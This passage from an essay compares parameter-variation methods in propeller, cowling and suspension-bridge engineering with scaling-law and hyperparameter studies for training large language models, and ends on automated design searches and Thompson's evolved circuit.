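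Crowley and Mixson suspected that a second omitted variable had affected their results. They had given one propeller a better cross-section, expecting it to be more efficient while absorbing the same power. It absorbed less power, probably because its blades had twisted to a different pitch under load. They concluded that nobody could compare propellers accurately without knowing their blade angles in flight.

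Biermann and Hartman isolated the effect of tip speed by running eight full-size propellers, 9.5 to 11 feet in diameter, in a wind tunnel at tip speeds from about 600 to 1,000 feet per second. They compared each propeller's efficiency with its own efficiency at a tip speed of half the speed of sound. In conditions matching take-off and climb, efficiency began to fall when the tip speed was between 0.5 and 0.7 of the speed of sound. At 0.8 of the speed of sound, the loss in some cases exceeded 20 per cent of the thrust power.

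The take-off loss was greatest with the blades set at about 20 degrees, measured three quarters of the way out from the hub. Durand's No. 3 has a pitch ratio of 0.9, so its blade angle there is about 21 degrees. A designer who scaled it up for a fast-turning engine could therefore have lost a fifth of the expected thrust on the runway, and the Stanford curves would not have shown the loss.

High tip speed also changed how propellers compared. Thick blades lost more efficiency than thin ones, and standard-width blades lost more than very wide ones. In both cases, the blade that lost more had been better at low speed, so at high speed the two were about equally efficient. A designer relying on low-speed tests could have chosen a blade for an advantage that disappeared in service.

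Adding a few fast runs to the Stanford programme might not have exposed the problem. Earlier NACA tests of full-size propellers, with the blades set at 10 degrees or less, had found little or no loss at tip speeds below about 1,000 feet per second (305 metres per second). An engineer who had checked tip speed only at those blade settings would have thought 301 metres per second safe.

Stack, Draley and colleagues, in a NACA report on a pair of two-blade propellers, later extended the tests to much higher airspeeds. They found serious losses once the tips passed 0.91 of the speed of sound, with efficiency falling by 9 to 22 per cent for each further tenth of the speed of sound. The tips of the propeller in the example also move forwards with the aircraft, so their total speed is about 308 metres per second, or 0.91 of the speed of sound. In level flight, the propeller would already be at the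 point where serious losses begin, and flying 10 per cent faster at the same J would take the tips almost to the speed of sound.

An omitted variable does less harm when readers are told about it. In *Characteristics of Six Propellers Including the High-Speed Range*, Theodorsen, Stickle and Brevoort (1937) published charts for aircraft flying at more than 300 miles per hour, though their wind tunnel reached little more than 100. To imitate flight at 300, they reduced the thrust to a ninth and the power to a twenty-seventh, which kept the shape of the slipstream the same. They stated that the blade tips moved far below the speed of sound, so readers knew the charts left out any loss from compression of the air.

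### An interaction: the engine cowling

A speed of 1,000 feet per second was nearly harmless at a 10-degree blade setting, but not at 20 degrees. This is an interaction, because the effect of speed depended on the blade setting. A much more public example came from Weick's work on engine covers, or cowlings, at NACA.

Weick's team tested ten cowlings on a Whirlwind engine in the nose of a cabin fuselage. They altered each one until the engine ran about as cool as it did without a cowling, then measured the drag. According to Hansen, the fuselage with a bare engine had more than three times the drag of the same fuselage with no engine and a rounded nose. The complete cowling reduced the drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling did.

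They then fitted the complete cowling to a Curtiss Hawk, and its top speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. The power needed to overcome drag rises with the cube of speed, and (137/118)³ is 1.57. If the engine and propeller delivered the same power in both flights, the cowling reduced the aircraft's drag at any given speed by about 36 per cent. A Lockheed Air Express went from 157 to 177 miles per hour, which implies a drag reduction of about 30 per cent by the same calculation.

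Early in 1929 NACA tried the cowling on a Fokker with three engines, one in the nose and one under each wing. It worked about as well as expected on the nose engine but gave no improvement on the wing engines. This was a surprise, because the tunnel tests had suggested that a cowling would help an engine in a nacelle, its own small housing, even more than an engine in front of a large fuselage.

The Fokker's wing engines hung slightly below the wing. The gap between wing and nacelle widened towards the rear, too quickly for the air to follow the surfaces smoothly. Filling in the gap helped only a little, so Weick's team made the nacelle's position a new variable and tested 21 positions. The best one put the nacelle in line with the wing and the propeller well ahead of the wing. In that position an uncovered engine reduced the wing's maximum lift, while a cowled one could increase it. After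 1932 nearly all American transports and bombers with wing-mounted radial engines used roughly this arrangement.

Parameter variation could deal with an interaction once someone knew which variable to add. The team learned about nacelle position only because they had tried the cowling on a third aircraft. Hansen thinks the cowling would have performed much worse on some other aircraft of the time, such as a Bellanca or a Stinson, because its benefit depended so much on the shape behind it. McAvoy, Schey and Young (1933), in *The Effect on Airplane Performance of the Factors That Must Be Considered*, reported flight tests on three aircraft. Most of the tests were on a Curtiss Sea Hawk, with three fuselage nose shapes and six types of cowling.

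The method stalled in a larger programme that NACA began in 1931, when manufacturers were adopting the cowling widely and new engines with two rows of cylinders were harder to cool. One group varied the cooling fins on the cylinders, another tested small models of cowlings, and a third was to check their results at full size. The third group began testing in 1933 and soon had problems. The tunnel could not reproduce speeds above climbing speed, and the baffles, metal plates that guide air round the hot cylinders, fitted too loosely. No one at the laboratory could make sense of some of the drag measurements, and engineers began to suspect that something unpredictable governed how well a cowling worked.

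Theodore Theodorsen, who headed the laboratory's small physics division, had warned of this kind of difficulty in a 1931 report on wing sections. He wrote that a science can develop "on a purely empirical basis" only for so long. Theory, as he described it, arranges and simplifies known facts, and it becomes necessary once those facts are no longer few and obvious. He added that tests may be easy to run but very hard to analyse, so laboratories tend to produce more results than theory can explain or industry can use.

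Theodorsen suggested that the nacelle's blunt rear caused the odd drag readings, and proposed a new investigation of the airflow. Theodorsen, Brevoort and Stickle gave the first results in *Full-Scale Tests of N.A.C.A. Cowlings*. They still varied parameters extensively, testing more than a dozen cowling noses and about a dozen rear sections, or skirts. Instead of a running engine, they used a dummy fitted with real cylinders, one of which had a heater inside, and an electric motor turned the propeller. They recorded how the air moved through and around the unit with more than 100 pressure tubes, whereas Weick's team had mostly measured total drag and engine temperature.

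They also treated the cowling as a pump that pushes cooling air through the engine. The air first has to get past the cylinders and then out through a slot at the back, much as an electric current passes through two resistances in a row. Their formula can be written as

(Q/FV)² = (ΔP/q) ÷ (1/K² + 1/K₂²)

Q is the volume of cooling air per second, F the frontal area of the nacelle and V the airspeed. ΔP is the pressure difference between the front of the cowling and the exit, and q is ½ρV², the pressure of the oncoming air. K measures how easily air passes through the engine, and K₂ is the area of the exit slot as a fraction of F. With ΔP/q at a typical 1.1, the formula gives these values of Q/FV:

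| | Exit slot 0.15 | Exit slot 0.30 | Increase in cooling air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight baffles (K = 0.05) | 0.050 | 0.052 | 4 per cent |
| No baffles (K = 0.5) | 0.151 | 0.270 | 79 per cent |

Two engineers who each doubled the exit slot could therefore get very different results if only one had a tightly baffled engine. Hansen reports that some manufacturers enlarged the exit to get more cooling and failed, sometimes losing the whole advantage in drag. The formula turns the baffling from a background condition into a variable, which Hitchcock and Woodward would count as a deeper explanation.

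The team found that tight baffles were better than loose ones, and that a cowling should admit no more air than the engine needs. The early cowlings had cooled their engines by admitting far too much. The later work also showed that a properly cowled and baffled engine could run cooler than a bare one. In their propeller report, Theodorsen and colleagues described another interaction, which had led to calculated efficiencies above 100 per cent. They calculated a propeller's thrust by adding the nacelle's drag, measured with the propeller removed, to the net pull of the whole unit. Suppose a propeller pulls with 100 pounds, and the nacelle has 30 pounds of drag alone but only 15 in the slipstream. The net pull is 85 pounds, and adding 30 gives a thrust of 115. With some cowlings the slipstream reduced the drag in this way, so they recommended testing all propellers on one standard nacelle.

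The cowling's history supports a modest version of Theodorsen's argument. The tests of 21 nacelle positions show that plain testing could still solve a hard problem. Some of the trouble in 1933 came from a slow tunnel and loose baffles, which called for better equipment. Engineers at the aircraft maker Vought had also worked out on their own that the early cowlings wasted air. But despite years of cowling data, the laboratory could not tell which differences mattered. It made progress when Theodorsen used fairly simple physics to decide what else to measure, though he had no theory that could predict a cowling's performance without tests.

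### A change of regime: the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

In the 1930s, American engineers built suspension bridges with longer, lighter and more slender decks, and the bridges stood. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940, took the trend further.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Span ÷ width | Span ÷ depth of deck stiffening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 47 | 168 |
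| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 31 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 72 | 350 |

The deck rose and fell in light winds, even during construction. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, it began to twist instead, with the two halves of the main span tilting in opposite directions. The twisting changed the angle at which the deck met the wind, and the changing wind forces drove the twisting further. After about an hour the main span broke up and fell into the water.

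A heavy, stiff deck barely moves in such a wind, so this kind of oscillation had been too small to affect the design of the period's larger bridges. Nobody could have found the danger by extrapolating from those successes, because the trend would have continued smoothly until the twisting took over. With the cowling, by contrast, the same physical effects were present throughout and only their combination changed.

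P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker (1977), in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*, found the same pattern in the collapses of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows. In each case engineers had started with a successful type of bridge and gradually made it larger or lighter. A factor that had mattered little in the early examples became decisive in a later one. The designers had generally followed accepted methods but had lost sight of the limits within which those methods were valid.

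Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote about failure, took up their findings in *Design Paradigms* (1994). He argued that long success makes engineers forget why the early designs were cautious. Wind wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, deliberately made his bridges stiff. Designers in the 1930s knew of those failures but didn't think they applied to modern bridges. Petroski also noted that the accidents came about thirty years apart, roughly a professional generation. This is weaker evidence, because a handful of accidents chosen because they were famous can't establish a cycle, but the account of how each bridge failed doesn't depend on it.

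The Tacoma bridge also shows that having a theory does not always prevent this problem. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading expert on deflection theory, which calculates how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge share a load as they move. The theory correctly showed that a long bridge could carry its traffic and resist a steady sideways wind with much less stiffening than older methods required. But it treated the wind as a steady push and left out how a moving deck changes the wind's force on it, just as Durand's map left out tip speed.

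Trust in theory even helped to override a warning based on past cases. Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the design in 1938 for a federal lender, found that it was much narrower for its length than any existing bridge. He suggested widening the deck from 39 feet to 52, but backed down, partly because of Moisseiff's reputation and calculations. Although Condron had no theory of how a bridge twists in the wind, he had good reason to worry because the design lay well outside the range of experience.

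### The cost of testing every combination

An obvious remedy is to test more variables in more combinations. Durand needed 48 models for five features, one with three values and four with two. Each extra feature with two values doubles the number. Suppose he had added blade thickness, the number of blades, the stiffness of the wood, the body behind the propeller and the tip speed, with two values of each:

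48 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,536

At 48 combinations a year, the tests would have taken 32 years. Testing two tip speeds could show that efficiency falls somewhere between 80 and 300 metres per second, but not where the fall begins. Testing three values of each of the ten features would raise the number of combinations to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Engineers can avoid most of this work by assuming features interact only in pairs. They would then need to find 66 quantities for the grid of 1,536 combinations: one baseline, 11 separate effects (two for pitch ratio and one for each of the other nine features) and 54 pair effects. In principle, testing 66 well-chosen combinations would be enough, but would leave no extra results for checking errors. The assumption may also be false. At Stanford, the effect of blade width seemed to depend on the face and the outline together. Engineers need some other reason,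 from theory or experience, to believe that such three-way interactions are rare or small.

Even a complete grid of tests covers only the variables the experimenters chose to vary. Weick's team could have tested a thousand cowlings in front of a fuselage without learning how one would perform under a wing.

### How engineers protect themselves

The simplest defence is to stay inside the tested range. For a propeller, this means keeping to the pitch ratios and values of J on the curves, and also to the tip speeds of the tests, even though no curve shows them. The combination of these values has to lie within the tested range too. Before Biermann and Hartman's tests, NACA had run some propellers at 1,000 feet per second and others with blades at 20 degrees, but this did not make it safe to assume that combining the two would be harmless.

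An engineer who refused to go beyond tested cases would never have built the Golden Gate Bridge, whose span was 700 feet longer than any before it. When engineers do go further, they usually add a margin, making the product stronger or more powerful than the calculation requires. Past errors help them decide how large the margin should be. An allowance of 10 per cent in power would have been enough for all five of the full-size propellers that Durand and Lesley compared with models. It would not have covered a 20 per cent loss of thrust at take-off, which had a different cause. A margin also protects only against the kind of failure it was meant for. The Tacoma bridge was much stronger than it needed to be to withstand a steady wind, but it had very little resistance to twisting.

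Staged full-scale trials can reveal problems that nobody has listed. NACA tested the cowling on a full-size engine in a wind tunnel, then on a small aircraft, and then on a larger one, the Fokker, which had engines in new places. The team tested the Fokker's nose and wing engines separately, so they could see where the cowling had stopped helping. The failure led to some disappointing speed trials, but the team could remove the cowlings. Trials work best when each stage changes only a few things, and when failure is visible and can be stopped and corrected without much loss. AI developers try new training methods on small models first for the same reason.

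Bridge builders can test models, though they cannot build a small bridge and lengthen it a little each year. The owners of the Tacoma bridge, worried by the movement of its deck, had hired F. B. Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, to study the movement on a model. Days before the collapse, he proposed cutting holes in the solid girders along the sides of the deck, or covering them with curved plates to smooth the flow of air. The owners were still arranging the work when the bridge fell. Farquharson later tested a large model of the replacement in a wind tunnel. The new bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep in place of the 8-foot solid girders.

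## Parameter variation in the training of AI models

The developers of a large language model can usually afford to train it at full size only once, so they have to choose its design before they can see how well it works. No theory lets them calculate the result accurately. Like Durand and Lesley, they rely on parameter variation, training many small models with different settings and using the results to choose settings for the large one.

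### What developers vary and what they measure

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probabilities depend on many adjustable numbers inside the model, which AI researchers call its parameters. Vincenti used "parameters" for the quantities an engineer sets, which AI researchers call hyperparameters or settings. Each of the many small steps in training adjusts the model's parameters so that it predicts a batch of text a little better.

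Four quantities matter most:

- Model size, N, is the number of parameters in the model.
- The amount of data, D, is the number of tokens the model trains on.
- The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters.
- The batch size is the number of tokens in each step.

Developers measure performance by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/10 would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the probability were always 1/5, the loss would be about 1.6, so a lower loss means better predictions. Like a propeller's efficiency, the loss describes the overall result, and a developer can measure it without knowing how the model arrives at its predictions.

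The number of arithmetic operations that training takes, C, is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

because each token needs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. A developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of the model therefore has to halve the data.

### Two laws for the best size of model

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues studied how a developer should divide a budget between model size and data. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also kept the size fixed and varied the shape. Shape mattered little: a model with 6 very wide layers (the stages of its calculation) came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

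Size, data and computation mattered much more, and their effects followed simple formulas, called scaling laws. Doubling the number of parameters, for example, lowered the loss by about 5 per cent if the model had enough data. The law with the greatest practical importance gave the best model size for a budget:

N ∝ C^0.73

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and arrived at a different law:

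N ∝ C^0.50

Suppose a developer has found the best size for a small budget and then gets 1,000 times as much computation. Since 1,000^0.73 is 155 and 1,000^0.50 is 32, the two laws lead to very different models:

| | Increase in model size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann's team estimated the exponent in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of computation. This gave an exponent of 0.50. Second, they fixed nine computation budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. The smallest models were too limited and the largest saw too little data, so the best size lay in between. This method gave an exponent of 0.49.

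For the third estimate they fitted a formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. At the best size, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from the second term as it lost from the third, which happens when

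αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) then gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values α = 0.339 and β = 0.285 make the exponent 0.46. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also used the research group Epoch AI's later refit of the same data, which gives 0.51.

Hoffmann's team tested their conclusion on a large model. Their company, DeepMind, had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The refitted formula shows what each model gained and lost:

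| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss, with E = 1.817 | 1.999 | 1.974 |

The calculated difference in loss is small, but Chinchilla did much better on a test covering 57 subjects, answering 67.6 per cent of questions correctly against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. It also needed about a quarter as much computation to run.

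This comparison is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but weaker evidence that the exponent is exactly 0.50, since any law that gave a much smaller model than Gopher would have passed the same test. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at that scale. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets. If so, their law would still give models that are too large.

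Kaplan's team had warned about extrapolating their law. They calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of about ten. Gopher's budget of 5.8 × 10²³ fell within that range. They also wrote that without a theory it was "difficult to determine in what circumstances" their predictions could be trusted. Developers still relied on the law for about two years, and most of the largest models of the period trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

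### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the way Kaplan's team had changed the learning rate during training. Developers normally raise the learning rate gradually at the start (warm-up) and then lower it gradually (decay). Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model and read off the losses of shorter runs partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This would have made short runs look worse than they needed to. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early part of training.

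Two groups tested the decay explanation in 2024 and found that it accounted for little of the difference. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's unadjusted result, an exponent of 0.88, as closely as they could. Then they corrected one thing after another on two sets of training text:

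| Correction | Exponent, first text collection | Exponent, second text collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer of a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting computation, so their counts were too low by about 10 per cent for the larger models and by as much as 90 per cent for the smallest.

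The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. A small model on a small budget should have finished training before then, but it performed badly until the warm-up ended. The lowest loss at small budgets therefore came from models that were too small and had trained on too much data. Because the law started from sizes that were too small, it overestimated how fast the best size grows with the budget.

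The batch size caused a similar problem. It was about half a million tokens for most runs, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Kaplan's team had noticed this and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate but left the other two errors in place, they got 0.72.

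Pearce and Song reached part of the same explanation mostly by algebra. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, the numbers a model uses to represent each token in its vocabulary. For models like those in the Chinchilla study, Pearce and Song found that

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings. A model with 10 million parameters on Kaplan's count has about 10 million more in its embeddings, so the count misses half of them. At 1 billion it misses less than 5 per cent. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla formula, counted parameters in Kaplan's way, and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used. The simulated results gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula they started from. Kaplan's measurements were therefore roughly what one would expect if the Chinchilla law were true.

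Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting than Porian's team does. They started from Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73, and counting alone can account for most of the difference between that and 0.50. Porian's team started from the unadjusted 0.88 and needed the warm-up and the tuning, as well as counting, to explain the difference. Their account is more complete because it also explains where the adjusted figure came from. They also trained much larger models than the five tiny ones Pearce and Song used to check their algebra.

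Kaplan's team left out the embeddings because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve. But a neat fit was a poor guide to whether the law was right. When Porian reproduced the mistaken law, a straight line on logarithmic scales accounted for more than 99.7 per cent of the variation in the results. The errors shrank steadily as the models grew, so they changed the slope of the line without scattering the points around it. The drift in bearing friction at Stanford had misled Durand in a similar way.

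Researchers settled the disagreement with better accounting and more tests, without needing a theory of how models learn. Kaplan's law had led developers to train oversized models for two years. Moderate errors in size would have mattered less, because by Kaplan's estimate a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. But the gap between the sizes the two laws recommend grows by a factor of almost five with every thousandfold increase in computation.

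### What the loss leaves out

The Chinchilla law gives the model size and amount of data that minimise loss for a fixed training budget, which at large scale is about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers may have other goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that they now deliberately train small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheaper to run. Similarly, the best propeller pitch ratio for cruising was not the best for take-off.

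The loss is also a poor predictor of some kinds of behavior. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages of text with Chinchilla and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher. Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on the loss, which the team had optimized, but it was no less likely to produce toxic text. A developer who wanted to know how size and data affected toxicity would have had to measure it separately.

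### Larger programmes for learning rate and batch size

Developers have since used the same method on the settings that the early studies handled badly. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models to find the best learning rate and batch size, using nearly a million hours of processor time and about 100 trillion tokens. They chose from eight learning rates, each about 1.4 times the one before, and eight batch sizes, each double the one before. They repeated the search for models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens.

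A Stanford propeller gave a designer one curve, while each of these searches gave a surface, with the loss as its height above a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. Every surface had a single low region with a fairly flat bottom. Li's team fitted formulas to the positions of the lowest points:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The team had not used that case to fit the formulas. They trained 120 models of that size with different settings, and the loss at the predicted settings was within 0.1 per cent of the lowest they found. The formulas also worked well when they changed the shape of the model or trained it on text that was more than half computer code.

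Li and colleagues called their law universal, but later measurements make this doubtful. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports similar experiments with smaller exponents. If a model is made ten times as large and trained on the same data, the best learning rate changes by a factor of 5.2 under Li's formula and 2.6 under the OpenEuroLLM formula. The OpenEuroLLM team also found that the best batch size depends slightly on model size, a dependence that Li's formula leaves out. When they tested their formulas on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the predicted learning rates were off by 37 per cent on average and the batch sizes by 22 per cent.

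Some of the disagreement probably comes from settings missing from the formulas. Li's team lowered the learning rate to the same small final value in every run. When they instead ended at a tenth of the peak, as is more usual, the best peak was lower. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with about 80 billion parameters, gives another reason. Its developers fitted their own law to models of about 5 billion and 10 billion parameters, and found that the result depended strongly on the type of formula and on which text they used to measure the loss. Their best learning rate was about 60 per cent higher than the one they calculated from another developer's published formula, even after roughly allowing for different schedules.

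Such differences may do little harm, because the loss surface is flat near its minimum, so a setting some distance from the best one can still give nearly the same loss. The flatness also makes the exact minimum hard to locate, so two careful teams can fit different exponents and both train good models. The differences become more serious when a developer extrapolates. Li's largest models had 1 billion parameters and the next largest had 540 million, so their test extrapolated only modestly beyond the other sizes.

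Other programmes have extrapolated further. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) tests models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters and uses the results to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion. When the best result in a search lay at the edge of the grid, the researchers extended the grid until the best result lay inside it. Durand could have used this precaution for features with only two values, since the better value was always at an edge.

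Developers also use the results of one set of experiments to plan the next. The second part of *Predictable Scale* (2025) used the formulas from the first part to set the learning rate and batch size while studying the effects of model size and data. These settings only had to be good enough that no model did badly because of poor tuning. This avoids the mistake that affected Kaplan's smaller models, as long as the formulas work about equally well at every size.

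### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for changing a model's settings as the model gets wider, so that the best settings for a small model remain the best for a large one. This reduces the measurement needed to choose a large model's learning rate. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced μP in 2020, and in 2022 Yang and a larger group used it to apply learning rates from small models to large ones.

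The main rule follows from how a layer works. Each value in a layer is a sum of the values in the layer before, each multiplied by a parameter. If the layer before has n values, the sum has n terms. At the start of training the parameters are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. A training step, however, moves the parameters in a coordinated way, so the changes tend to add up. With the usual training methods, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate, and so

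change in the layer's output ∝ n × learning rate

Suppose a developer finds the best learning rate for a model 256 values wide and then builds one 4,096 values wide. With the same learning rate, each training step would change an inner layer's output 16 times as much, which could make training fail. μP keeps the change the same by dividing that layer's learning rate by 16. It also sets rules for the parameters' starting values and for other parts of the model.

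This is close to similitude in propeller testing. Durand kept J the same for the model propeller and the full-size one, much as a developer using μP keeps n × learning rate the same for both AI models. In each case engineers can work out with a short argument which combination of quantities to hold constant, but they still have to find the best value by testing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, listing μP alongside the physicist's practice of rewriting a problem in quantities without units.

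The developer has an advantage over the propeller designer because the developer writes the training program and can adjust each layer separately. Durand could not change the viscosity of air to suit a small model propeller, so he had to leave some of the ratios unmatched.

Both methods can fail if the argument leaves out something that matters. μP began as a rule about width, and researchers later extended it to the number of layers. According to Li and colleagues, it does not show how to adjust the learning rate when the amount of data or the mixture of text changes, and it does not predict the best batch size. Large models normally train on more data than small ones, so a developer who relied on μP alone could carry over a learning rate that suited the new width but not the new amount of data. Li and colleagues' formulas, which come from measurements, account for the amount of data, but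 no underlying argument shows how far they extend.

### The alchemy dispute

In 2017 Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher, compared his field to alchemy. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) reports that he complained about the field's lack of theory and its reliance on trial and error. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, defended the field's methods. In a lecture on the epistemology of deep learning, he argued that working devices often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the teletype before information theory. He considered experiment without theory legitimate but inefficient, and he still thought the field needed a theory.

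Vincenti had used the steam engine to make the same point about engineering. The point is historically sound, but it answers only part of Rahimi's criticism. Engineers who can build working machines without a theory may still not know when those machines will stop working. Kaplan's team had a law that described their own models very well, but they said they could not tell where it would fail.

The complaint about trial and error applies to some AI research more than to the rest. In the scaling studies, researchers planned the comparisons and published the poor results along with the good ones, which let others find the error in Kaplan's law.

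In April 2026, Simon and colleagues accepted much of Rahimi's description. They say that researchers discovered most training methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they argue that a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is starting to form. They expect it to predict broad features of training, such as the loss, without tracking every parameter. They compare scaling laws to Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws for the planets, which people found by measurement and later derived from theory. In 2020, Kaplan's team had similarly hoped for a theory that would explain their scaling laws as the motion of molecules explains the behavior of a gas.

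Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because researchers can observe training completely. Durand could not see the air moving around his blades, but an AI researcher can record every parameter at every step. They think training is hard to understand because it is complex, since none of it is hidden. They believe a theory would reduce the need for tuning and help with safety, because governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

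Theorists have derived a few of the measured results. Porian and colleagues mention two theoretical studies of simplified learning systems in which the best model size grows as C^0.5, as it does in the Chinchilla law. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives practitioners' existing rule that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size. It also finds that when a developer tunes several settings together, many combinations perform nearly as well as the best one, which fits the flat surfaces that Li's team measured. These derivations came after the measurements and apply to simplified systems or to models of one fixed size. The developers of the 80-billion-parameter AliceAI model still had to train smaller models to find its learning rate.

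## What automated design does and does not leave on record

The researchers who measured scaling laws chose which models to train. Developers increasingly leave that choice to a program that tries a design, scores it and uses the score to pick the next one. The program produces a search record, which lists the designs it tried and their scores. Like a performance map, a search record matches settings to results, but the program picks its trials to raise the score, whereas the trials in a map are planned to compare designs.

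### A search in ten trials

Suppose a program is designing a propeller for one flying speed and keeps a new design only if the efficiency goes up. The trials below are invented.

| Trial | Pitch ratio | Width | Outline | Efficiency | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | wide | straight | 0.70 | start |
| 2 | 0.60 | wide | straight | 0.67 | no |
| 3 | 0.80 | wide | straight | 0.73 | yes |
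| 4 | 0.80 | narrow | tapered | 0.78 | yes |
| 5 | 0.90 | narrow | tapered | 0.80 | yes |
| 6 | 1.00 | narrow | tapered | 0.79 | no |
| 7 | 0.95 | narrow | tapered | 0.81 | yes |
| 8 | 0.93 | narrow | tapered | 0.80 | no |
| 9 | 0.97 | narrow | tapered | 0.80 | no |
| 10 | 0.94 | narrow | tapered | 0.80 | no |

The program has raised efficiency by 11 points. But in trial 4 it changed the blade's width and outline together, and it never tested them separately afterward. The five points gained in that trial may have come from the narrow blade alone or from the taper alone. The narrow blade may also have added eight points while the taper removed three, or neither may help without the other. A builder who later wants a wider blade for strength cannot tell from the record whether widening it would lower efficiency by zero, five or eight points.

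Two more trials at a pitch ratio of 0.80, one with a narrow, straight blade and one with a wide, tapered blade, would have separated the effects of width and taper at that pitch. The program instead used its last six trials on pitch ratios between 0.90 and 1.00, because designs in that range had scored well.

Automated searches often change several things at once. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 search records from four systems in which a large language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. They sorted the edits into nine kinds, such as tuning a number, fixing a bug or restructuring the algorithm, and found that 67 per cent fell into two or more kinds. The share of edits that changed more than one thing is probably higher, because an edit that altered two numbers could count as one kind.

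In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The programs had changed in the meantime, so their scores were not a fair comparison, and these repeats could not serve as the checks an engineer might make by repeating a test.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

By 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had used a search to design a circuit on a real chip. He then analysed the circuit to find out which parts mattered. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the work in detail.

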